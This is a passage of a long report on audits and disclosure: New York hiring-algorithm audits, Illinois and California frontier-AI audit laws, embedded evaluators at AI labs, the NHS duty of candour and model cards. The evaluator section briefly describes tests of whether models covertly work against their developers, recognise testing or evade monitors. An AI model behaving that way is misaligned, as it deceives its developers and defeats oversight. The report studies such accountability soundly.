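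That gap does not show how many companies broke the law, because the law may not cover some of this software. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has posted no audit and an outsider cannot tell whether it is violating the law or has decided that the law does not apply. Deciding that it is exempt carries little risk for an employer unless the city checks, and avoids the bad publicity and lawsuits that could follow from publishing a poor result.

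### What the published audits left out

The audits employers did publish were often weak evidence about their own hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers using the same tool, so a company can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. If that company sets a stricter cutoff than the others, its tool may exclude groups that do well in the pooled data.

Auditors can also use test data when there are too few real applicants. About 16% of the reports did so, and at least one used randomly generated scores. Random scores will put roughly half of every large group above the median, so the audit will look fair however the tool treats real applicants.

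Missing data are a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the calculation leaves those applicants out. Suppose that 50 more women had applied in the example above without stating their sex. The published impact ratio would still be 0.8. If the calculation included them, the ratio would be 0.53 if the tool had rejected them all, since it would have advanced 40 of 150 women, and 1.2 if it had advanced them all.

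Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, since it assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

The results also look better when one counts individual ratios than when one counts audits. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues found, 96% were above 0.8, yet 53% of the 116 audits in the later study had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both figures can be right because a report with 30 ratios, about the average for the 13 earlier reports, would have a roughly 70% chance of containing at least one low ratio if each independently had a 4% chance of being low. Some low ratios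 probably reflect chance in small groups.

Some auditors and vendors made sweeping claims. One auditor stated that tools had "passed" even though demographic data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces Local Law 144. The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department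 had found one.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. They expect stricter enforcement, which would benefit their firm commercially. The firm, DCI Consulting, produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues analysed.

Local Law 144 has therefore revealed some disparities, but nobody appears to have measured whether employers changed their tools or discriminated less as a result. Even comparing reports over time is difficult. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and they could rarely tell from the reports whether the tool had changed in between.

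### Illinois and California

Illinois has passed the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Senate Bill 315 covers companies that build the most advanced models, known as frontier models, and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. This revenue threshold is much harder to dispute than the test in New York, where employers decide whether they need an audit by interpreting what their software does. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, and the audit requirement begins in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

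Each developer must write and publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its models and manages the risks of using them internally. It must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from making companies describe their safety processes to making them show that the processes work. But developers write their own frameworks, so a company that promises little may pass more easily than one that promises a lot.

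The developer publishes a redacted version of the report and sends copies to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency, according to Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, The X Radio reports. Each penalty is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers.

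One critic of the Illinois bill told a legislative committee that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Lawmakers then clarified auditors' qualifications and the contents of an audit, partly in response to requests from Anthropic, whose audits the law will probably govern. TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that auditors would make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certification.

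California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405 in 2026, creating a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. According to an earlier analysis by the California Legislature, the bill applied to audits required by some other state law, so the registry would not itself require any developer to have an audit. A second law, Senate Bill 813, sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. These organizations will need to show relevant expertise, but the scheme is voluntary, according to Senator McNerney's office. California will therefore have rules for auditors before it has many audits for them to carry out. Illinois does require audits, but few people have experience of conducting them.

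### The White House accord and evaluators inside AI companies

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether its safety controls work. The accord is voluntary, and the companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already gone further earlier that month, when both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, had started work on these terms. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

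The table compares the accord, as described in Business Standard's *US AI accord*, with two of these arrangements. The terms for METR come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and those for Apollo come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi.

| | White House accord | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
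| Who chooses the auditor | The company | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Not set in detail | Six people with access like that of internal risk teams, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff |
| Standard | No common testing method | No agreed standard | Four claims chosen in advance |
| Who sees the result | A committee of the company's board | The public, with narrow redactions | The public, with redactions |
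| What follows a failure | The committee should make sure the company fixes it | Possible bad publicity | Possible bad publicity |

The redaction rules matter because a company could use them to remove an embarrassing finding. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic's less trusted evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs approval to publish.

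At OpenAI, Apollo is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that it has not happened during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but it may not redact anything just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

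The other agreements are narrower. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader assessment. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of model behaviour and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which makes it closer to a contractor than an auditor.

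Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of them seem able to talk to staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which may well deter employees from sharing bad news.

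OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The first two points are fair, but OpenAI can still turn down a request.

Some staff may have further reason for caution. OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but employees who believe their account have a reason not to talk, whether or not it is true.

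### Proposals for stronger audits

In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside scrutiny of AI companies, set out a fuller model in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Under this model, auditors would have deep and timely access, assess the whole organisation as well as individual models, and keep checking as risks changed. The paper also proposes AI Assurance Levels.

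The idea of levels is familiar from accounting, where a full audit supports more confidence in a company's accounts than a brief review does. Levels would be useful for AI because auditors could all report that they found no problem after doing very different amounts of work. For example:

| What the auditor examined | What a clean result supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's policies | The policies cover the right risks | Staff may ignore them |
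| A finished model, by giving it tasks | The model behaved well in those tests | It may behave differently elsewhere, or recognise that it is being tested |
| Training records, internal logs and staff interviews | The examined records show no serious failure | Other records may show one, or someone may have hidden the evidence |

METR tried assessing whole companies before either firm made its pledge. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering them all. METR could disclose only the private information that the companies approved.

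In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and publish assessments promptly, and that readers be told about any redactions and limits on access. The proposal would address the main dispute at OpenAI more directly than an assurance level could, because an auditor can have excellent technical access and still not hear what worried employees know.

### The case for frontier audits, and the case that they only reassure

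The main argument for such audits is that AI companies cannot publish everything the public would need to judge their safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information would help people misuse a model and some is commercially sensitive. An outsider who has seen the evidence can report a conclusion without releasing all the evidence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outsiders can also find problems that a company's own staff miss, because they have specialist knowledge and can think of new ways to probe a model.

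Critics reply that auditors lack reliable tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize test results beyond the settings in which researchers tested a model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks the problem gets worse as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. This is a strong objection to declaring a model safe, but a weaker one to the Illinois audits, because an auditor doesn't need to predict a model's behavior to check whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. However, a company with poor tests could still pass such an audit.

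An auditor's dependence on the developer is a harder problem to solve. Frontier AI auditors may have a stronger conflict of interest than hospital accreditors because they may have only a handful of possible clients. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. However, it pays Accenture, a consultancy with which it already ran a joint business group, to evaluate its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it could still lose business over a harsh report. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties.

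Nonprofits that fund their own work avoid this conflict, although they still need the company to grant them access. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. A public body could collect the money and assign the auditor, so that a developer couldn't hire a more lenient one the next year. Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running its law, and could in principle pay for audits the same way.

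Scope and time also limit audits. According to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on site, and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Such a refusal is more useful to readers than a report that finds no problems after rushed tests.

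METR's team at Anthropic has more time, but Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. A rough calculation shows when he is right. Suppose six people each read 100 randomly chosen records a day for 80 working days, from a total of 10 million:

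share of records read = (6 × 100 × 80) ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.48%

If 1,000 of the records contain a certain kind of misbehaviour, the team has about a 99% chance of reading at least one. The chance falls to about 38% if 100 do, and to about 5% if 10 do. Six people could therefore find a common problem but would probably miss a rare one unless they knew where to look. Automated monitors can help by flagging suspicious records. Employees can help too, which is another reason why restrictions on interviewing them matter.

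A narrow audit can still be valuable if readers know what it leaves out. Apollo's reports will list the questions Apollo could not assess, which few of the New York hiring audits did clearly. But a series of narrow audits can all miss the same thing. As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. The Illinois audits are supposed to check much of that from 2028.

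## Telling patients when care has gone wrong

A hospital can record an incident, investigate it and change its procedures without the patient finding out. Open disclosure means telling patients, or their families, when care has harmed the patient. It has been a legal duty in England since 2014. Some American hospitals go further and offer compensation before the patient asks.

### What a hospital does, step by step

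Suppose a patient receives penicillin although his notes record an allergy, and he collapses and needs intensive care. Staff must first recognise that the drug, not his illness, caused the collapse. Once he is well enough, a senior doctor tells him in person that he was given penicillin despite the allergy in his notes, and that nobody yet knows why the warning failed. The doctor apologises and explains how the hospital will investigate.

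Weeks later, the hospital tells him what it found. If the hospital was responsible for lasting harm, it may also offer redress, such as money or further treatment. Having two conversations lets staff speak promptly without guessing at causes.

Disclosure could be fairer to patients, reduce what hospitals pay in legal claims, or help staff learn and so make care safer. Each benefit needs its own evidence. The case for fairness is partly moral, because patients deserve to know what happened to them even if telling them costs the hospital money. But it takes evidence to show whether patients actually get honest and humane explanations, and England's experience suggests that a legal duty does not guarantee them.

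### England's duty of candour

Robbie Powell died in 1990, aged 10, and his parents spent years in the courts trying to find out why. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, says in its guidance *Regulation 20* (2022) that their case showed care providers had no legal duty to tell families the truth. A later inquiry into failings at Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust recommended a statutory duty of candour. This duty has applied to NHS trusts since November 2014 and to other providers since April 2015. Doctors and nurses also have a professional duty of candour, which their own regulators enforce.

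The statutory duty includes a general requirement to be open and a fixed procedure for "notifiable safety incidents". To qualify, an incident must be unintended or unexpected and must happen during care that CQC regulates. A healthcare professional must also reasonably think that it has caused, or could still cause, death or at least moderate harm. Moderate harm is significant but not permanent, and needs extra care, such as an unplanned readmission. The thresholds differ slightly for providers other than NHS trusts. Near misses do not count, so if a nurse stops the penicillin in time, only the general requirement applies.

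CQC gives examples, including these:

| What happened | Notifiable? | CQC's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A patient received double her dose of lithium for several days, was poisoned and recovered | Yes | The dose was wrong and she had to go into hospital |
| A dentist wore latex gloves and a child with an unknown allergy had a severe reaction | Yes | The child had an allergic reaction and needed treatment to prevent death; nobody needs to be at fault |
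| A heart bypass went to plan, but the patient had a stroke during it and died | No | Nothing unexpected happened in the care itself |

The dental and surgical cases are hard to tell apart. CQC says that "unexpected" refers to the care, not its outcome, but the dentist's care also went to plan until the child reacted. Hospital staff applying this distinction on a busy ward may well reach different answers.

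Once an organisation knows of a notifiable incident, it must tell the patient or family in person, say sorry, explain what is known and describe any further enquiries. It must also offer reasonable practical and emotional support, then write with the results of its enquiries and an apology. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024), the Care Quality Commission can sanction a provider that fails to do this by imposing conditions, issuing warning notices and fines, cancelling its registration, or prosecuting it without a warning.

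### How well providers follow the duty

The same document reports what patients, staff and organisations told the government about the duty in 2024. Only 23% thought that providers complied correctly after a notifiable incident, and the answers varied greatly between groups:

| Respondents | Agreed that providers comply correctly | Agreed that providers engage meaningfully and compassionately |
|---|---|---|
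| Health or care professionals | 39% | 38% |
| Organisations | 31% | 33% |
| Individuals giving personal views | 16% | 15% |
| Patients or service users | 4% | 4% |
| Family members | 0% | 3% |

These figures don't measure how often providers comply, because the department received only 261 responses, all from people who chose to reply. Patients with a grievance had more reason to respond, professionals were judging their own workplaces, and many respondents seemed to confuse the statutory duty with the professional one. An auditor could measure compliance by taking a random sample of harm events from medical records and checking whether each patient got a conversation, an apology and a letter.

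Even that audit could miss part of the problem, because a trust can complete every required step and still leave a family feeling that nobody has spoken to them honestly. Respondents described impersonal template letters and staff who treated the process as a formality.

A trust also decides for itself how serious the harm was, and so whether it must follow the procedure, much as employers decide whether they need an audit under New York's hiring law. At Sherwood Forest Hospitals, staff failed to give a man with a brain tumour and diabetes insipidus (a condition that makes the body lose too much water) his essential medication for 48 hours. He lost more than three litres of fluid and could have died, but the trust graded the harm as low. It accepted a grade of moderate only after an outside investigation, according to the Public Service Ombudsman's *Ombudsman launches investigation into duty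 of candour* (2026).

Staff can grade harm wrongly without trying to avoid the duty. The definitions in the regulation were linked to England's old incident reporting system, and respondents complained that they do not match those of its replacement, LFPSE. Under LFPSE, the patient who collapses after penicillin and recovers has suffered severe harm. Under the duty of candour his harm is moderate, because severe harm there has to be permanent. He is owed an explanation either way, but staff have to grade the same event twice on different scales.

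The ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public services, began a wider investigation of the duty in 2026 and plans to report in 2027. The cases that prompted it are upheld complaints, so they show how candour fails but not how often. In one, a Liverpool hospital gave an 18-year-old adrenaline into a vein instead of a muscle, then denied giving her the drug. She became critically ill and spent years trying to find out why.

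The public inquiry into the murders of babies by Lucy Letby, a nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital, reported in September 2026. It found that across the NHS the process for carrying out the duty had become "a defensive mechanism rather than an involvement mechanism", as quoted in Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*. Parents at the hospital learned from the press that more babies than expected had died there.

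Weak enforcement may be part of the reason. The CQC generally leaves providers to investigate notifiable incidents, although it can look into particular cases (CQC, 2022). In the 2024 exercise, 52% of respondents thought its enforcement was inadequate. Rob Behrens, a former ombudsman, told the Letby inquiry that fines were "so puny" that they did not deter anyone, The Independent reported. The government announced its review of the duty in December 2023, and the ombudsman was still calling for the review's conclusions in 2026.

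### American programmes that offer compensation

A communication-and-resolution programme combines disclosure with a decision about compensation. The hospital tells the patient about the harm, investigates whether the care was reasonable and reports back. If the care was not reasonable and caused the injury, the hospital apologises and offers compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. If the care was reasonable, staff explain why, and the hospital defends itself if the patient sues.

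England's duty requires an apology regardless of fault, but not payment. The American approach is more useful to an injured patient who needs money for care, but it gives the hospital a financial interest in the outcome of its own investigation. Programmes therefore often encourage patients to have a lawyer when they discuss compensation.

The best-known evidence comes from the University of Michigan Health System, which began its programme in 2001. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared claims before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007:

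| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | −30% |

The average monthly cost of liability also fell by about 59%. These results are evidence against the common fear that patients who learn about mistakes will sue in large numbers. They are weaker evidence that the programme caused the fall, because the study had no comparison group and claims may have been declining across Michigan. If claims would have fallen by 20% without the programme, the expected rate would have been 5.62 per 100,000, and the programme would account for a further fall of about 20%, not 36%. The health system also employed its own doctors and ran its own insurance company, so it could decide on an offer more easily than a hospital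 whose doctors have separate insurers.

Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017) later reached more cautious conclusions in Massachusetts, where they followed 989 events at two academic medical centres and two of their community hospitals. About 91% of the events did not qualify for compensation, the median payment was $75,000, and only 5% led to a claim or lawsuit. These results are reassuring about the cost of disclosure, but they do not show how many patients would have sued without the programme.

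A 2018 study by Kachalia, Mello and colleagues compared trends at these hospitals with trends at similar hospitals. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the hospitals with programmes, while most other measures of liability did not change significantly and none got worse. A hospital considering such a programme can reasonably expect that disclosure won't raise its costs, but should not count on savings like Michigan's.

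### Why protecting an apology may not prevent a lawsuit

Most American states have apology laws, which stop a patient's lawyer from using certain expressions of regret as evidence in court. Many of these laws protect expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault, which tell the patient more about what went wrong. A surgeon in such a state can safely say "I'm sorry this happened to you", but "I'm sorry I cut the wrong vessel" may still be used against her.

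Studies of apology laws have reached different conclusions. *Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011) compared states over time and found faster settlements and smaller payments in cases of severe injury. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) used an insurer's records for doctors in one specialty. It found no substantial benefit for doctors who perform surgery and a higher risk of lawsuits for those who do not. This may be because an apology can alert patients to errors they would not otherwise have noticed.

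Neither study measured whether doctors apologised more often or more sincerely, so the results concern a rule of evidence, not disclosure as a whole. A hospital that apologises, explains the cause and offers to pay for the harm may get a very different response from one whose doctors only express regret.

### Whether disclosure makes care safer

There is much less evidence that telling patients makes care safer. The Michigan and Massachusetts studies measured claims, costs and how cases were handled, not whether later patients came to less harm. Claims could fall because care became safer or because patients had better conversations with staff about the same number of mistakes.

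The proposed mechanism is still plausible, because patients and relatives see things that staff do not, and a hospital that has promised a family an explanation has to look for one. In the Sherwood Forest case, the ombudsman found that staff had missed the same drug during an admission a month earlier. A frank review after the first omission might have prevented the second. But it took an outside investigation to uncover the pattern, and some professionals who answered the government's questions said that organisations rarely had opportunities to share lessons with each other.

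### Fear, uncertainty and form letters

When the government asked what limits candour, respondents most often pointed to a wider culture of blame. Some also mentioned fear of litigation, and the sums involved help to explain that fear. The National Audit Office's *Costs of clinical negligence* (2025) puts the cost of claims settled in England in 2024–25 at £3.6 billion, up from £1.1 billion in 2006–07 after adjusting for inflation. The number of claims settled rose from 5,625 to 13,329 over the same period. The duty of candour began partway through this period and has clearly not been enough to bring costs down, although they might have risen further without it.

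NHS guidance tries to separate an apology from liability. CQC tells providers that saying sorry is not an admission of fault, and quotes NHS Resolution, which manages claims against the NHS, as confirming that an apology does not affect a hospital's cover. But Jeremy Hunt, who was health secretary when the duty of candour began, told the House of Commons that trust lawyers advise trusts to ignore it when legal action is likely, according to Hansard's *NHS Accountability* (2026). The minister who replied called this an important issue but did not confirm that it happens. American programmes try to remove the conflict by involving the people who handle claims in the disclosure process, so that the hospital does not promise openness while its lawyers prepare to deny liability.

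Uncertainty about what caused the harm is a harder problem. A very ill patient may have got worse because an antibiotic was late or because of the infection itself, and the doctor who treated him may not see how he does after he leaves the ward. Health workers told the government that they often cannot be sure an incident caused the harm. Disclosure in stages helps, because staff can say "we gave the antibiotic four hours late and are finding out whether it made a difference". Sometimes the hospital never finds out for certain, and to be honest with the family it has to tell them that too.

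The usual remedies for form letters are training and time. CANDOR, AHRQ's toolkit for American hospitals, includes practice in difficult conversations and support for the staff involved. Respondents in England also asked for training, but said that workloads left little time for the duty. A template is useful for reminding a tired doctor to include the next steps, as long as someone who knows the case writes the explanation.

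### When AI contributed to the error

Suppose an AI scribe leaves a patient's penicillin allergy out of a clinic note, a doctor signs the note, and a colleague later prescribes the drug. The hospital could truthfully tell the patient that the note was wrong. It is less clear whether the hospital must add that software wrote it, since most rules on telling patients about AI cover its use, not its mistakes. California requires a notice on many AI-written messages about a patient's care unless a clinician has reviewed them, and Texas requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

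On one view, existing duties already cover the error. The conditions for a notifiable incident in England do not depend on whether a person or a machine made the mistake, and the latex case shows that nobody has to be at fault. If a hospital must explain what it knows, and it knows that the scribe omitted the allergy, leaving this out would be hard to justify.

Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, argue that hospitals deciding whether to tell patients about an AI tool should consider how much harm it could do and whether patients could act on the information. The same considerations mostly favour disclosure after a harmful error. A patient who knows that an AI scribe wrote his note can ask staff to check his other notes or not to use the scribe at his next visit.

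The main objection to naming the software is that it can sound like an excuse. The hospital chose the scribe and a doctor signed the note, so "the AI made a mistake" may leave a patient thinking that nobody is responsible. This is a good reason not to blame the software, but the doctor can still mention it by saying that the scribe omitted the allergy, that she failed to notice, and that the hospital is responsible for both.

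Staff may not know that AI was involved. In the earlier illustrative example, clinicians noticed half of an AI scribe's errors and linked 30% of those to the software. If disclosure relied on clinicians alone, patients could learn of AI's part in at most 15% of errors. The share would probably be higher for errors that cause serious harm, since hospitals investigate those more closely.

Such an investigation may also find that the scribe made the same mistake in other patients' notes. CQC says the duty still applies when a provider discovers a past incident through a review of old cases or a large patient recall. If the hospital searched its records and found 40 missing allergies, three of which had led to moderate harm, it would have to follow the full procedure for those three patients. It would also need to correct the other 37 patients' notes, and could hardly do so openly without telling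 them why.

The hospital may still be unable to explain why the scribe failed, because only the supplier has the necessary records. A bill known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster, could help in some cases. It would require public bodies to be candid with official inquiries and investigations, and Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* says it could also cover a private company whose defective software caused significant harm to the public. The House of Commons approved the bill unanimously in July 2026 and sent it to the House of Lords, AP (2026) reported. But few medical errors lead to a public inquiry, so what a patient learns about the software will usually depend on what its supplier has told the hospital.

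## Stating what an AI system cannot do and where it has failed

A supplier can tell a hospital about an AI system's limits before anyone uses it, or about a failure after it happens. Disclosure before use is usually a model card, a short document stating what the system is for, how its developer tested it and where people should not rely on it. Disclosure after a failure has no standard form, and the developer often decides when to make it.

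### What a model card tells a hospital

The published research on the Adelaide hip-fracture detector contains enough information to fill in a card:

| Field | What the card could state | What a hospital could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finds hip fractures on x-rays so that staff can admit the patient to an orthopaedic team | Refuse requests to use it for anything else |
| Population tested | 400 hip images from Adelaide and 81 from Stanford; no record of the scanners used or of patients' race | Test it on images from its own scanners and patients |
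| Performance by subgroup | At the preset threshold, found 95.5% of fractures in Adelaide and 75% at Stanford | Set its own threshold |
| Known failures | Wrong about three of six hips with abnormal bones or joints; missed one obvious fracture | Have a radiologist check these patients' images first |
| Uses to avoid | Hips with metal implants | Keep these images away from the software |

The purpose field matters because the detector's use determines which errors are most serious. If staff use it to speed up admissions, a patient whose fracture it misses can still get the usual diagnosis from a doctor, but if they use it to decide who can go home, the same error could lead them to discharge someone with a broken hip.

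Subgroup figures often rest on very few patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives a median sample size of 300 for the devices that reported one. If a tenth of 300 patients had the condition and a third of those were over 80, the card's detection rate for people over 80 would rest on ten patients. If the software detected the condition in nine of them, the card could accurately report a rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. A useful card therefore gives the number of patients beside each percentage.

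The card also separates known failures from untested uses. The researchers saw the detector make mistakes on abnormal bones but never tested it on metal implants, so its performance on them is unknown. If the card lists both together under "limitations", a hospital can't tell which problem needs a safeguard and which needs a test. The card also needs a version number, because a software update can make any of these entries wrong.

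### From voluntary cards to a federal rule and back

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to report performance separately for different groups of people, since a good average can hide poor performance for one group. Their two examples were a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores how toxic an online comment is. Model cards have since become common on Hugging Face, but many are incomplete. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 of them and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and neglected the sections on limitations and evaluation.

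In 2020, Sendak and colleagues at Duke adapted the idea for clinicians with a one-page "Model Facts" label, based on the labels on food and medicines. Their published example describes Duke's own sepsis tool and warns staff not to use it in intensive care without further evaluation.

The US government then required similar disclosures for predictive tools in certified electronic health record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies these systems, and 99% of American hospitals reported having a certified one in 2024. From January 2025, developers who supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, as part of a certified system had to give users 31 facts about the tool, known as source attributes. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive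 AI in certified records.

According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the required facts included who developed and funded the tool, its intended uses, the uses outside its scope, and a description of its training and test data. Funding can matter as much as accuracy, since a hospital might look harder at a tool that recommends a drug if the drug's manufacturer funded the tool.

Shortly before the rule took effect, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, ONC proposed to abolish the requirement to disclose these attributes. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. It removes every source attribute requirement and no longer requires developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to Legal 500's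 *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

The other formats were always voluntary, so they remain available:

| Format | Who completes it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model card (2019) | Developer | Voluntary for most models |
| Model Facts label (2020) | Hospital or developer | Voluntary |
| Source attributes (required from January 2025) | Developers of certified health records | Requirement ends on 28 December 2026 |
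| Coalition for Health AI's Applied Model Card (draft released in 2024) | Supplier | Voluntary |

The coalition designed its card partly to help suppliers meet the federal rule, so some suppliers will soon have less reason to complete it.

### Why ONC dropped the requirement

ONC gave its reasons in the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025). Developers had told it that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to study this information while treating patients. ONC had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened a source attribute, or that the requirement had led any hospital to remove a bad algorithm or test one on its own data. It had once estimated that better choices of sepsis software alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but now concluded that the expected benefits were not appearing. It also accepted developers' complaint that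 the requirement applied to them but not to the many other companies that sell similar tools.

The lack of evidence is a weaker argument against the requirement than it seems, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year and hospitals had little reason to publish records of who had read about their software. ONC could have commissioned a survey. But the requirement's supporters do not seem to have measured its benefits either, so ONC may be right that it achieved little.

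ONC's point about busy clinicians also doesn't account for the people who can use the information most. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) argues that the card's real readers are the teams that buy software, govern its use and monitor its safety. They can study a card for an hour before buying a tool, and return to it later to compare what the supplier promised with what the tool did. The California Attorney General's Office (2026), in a letter about the proposal, compared the card to a nutrition label. Few shoppers read every nutrition label, but a hospital dietitian might read them when planning meals, and many patients would benefit.

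ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole package of changes. The American Hospital Association asked it to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC has said it may revisit AI oversight in its next rule, which could appear in draft before the end of 2026, but has not committed to new transparency requirements.

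Developers may still have to disclose some of the same facts under customer contracts, FDA rules or nondiscrimination law, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and require them again with each update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody who can judge the answers. Legal 500 notes that ONC assumes developers will spend what they save on innovation, so hospitals should not expect lower prices in return.

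### How much developers disclose

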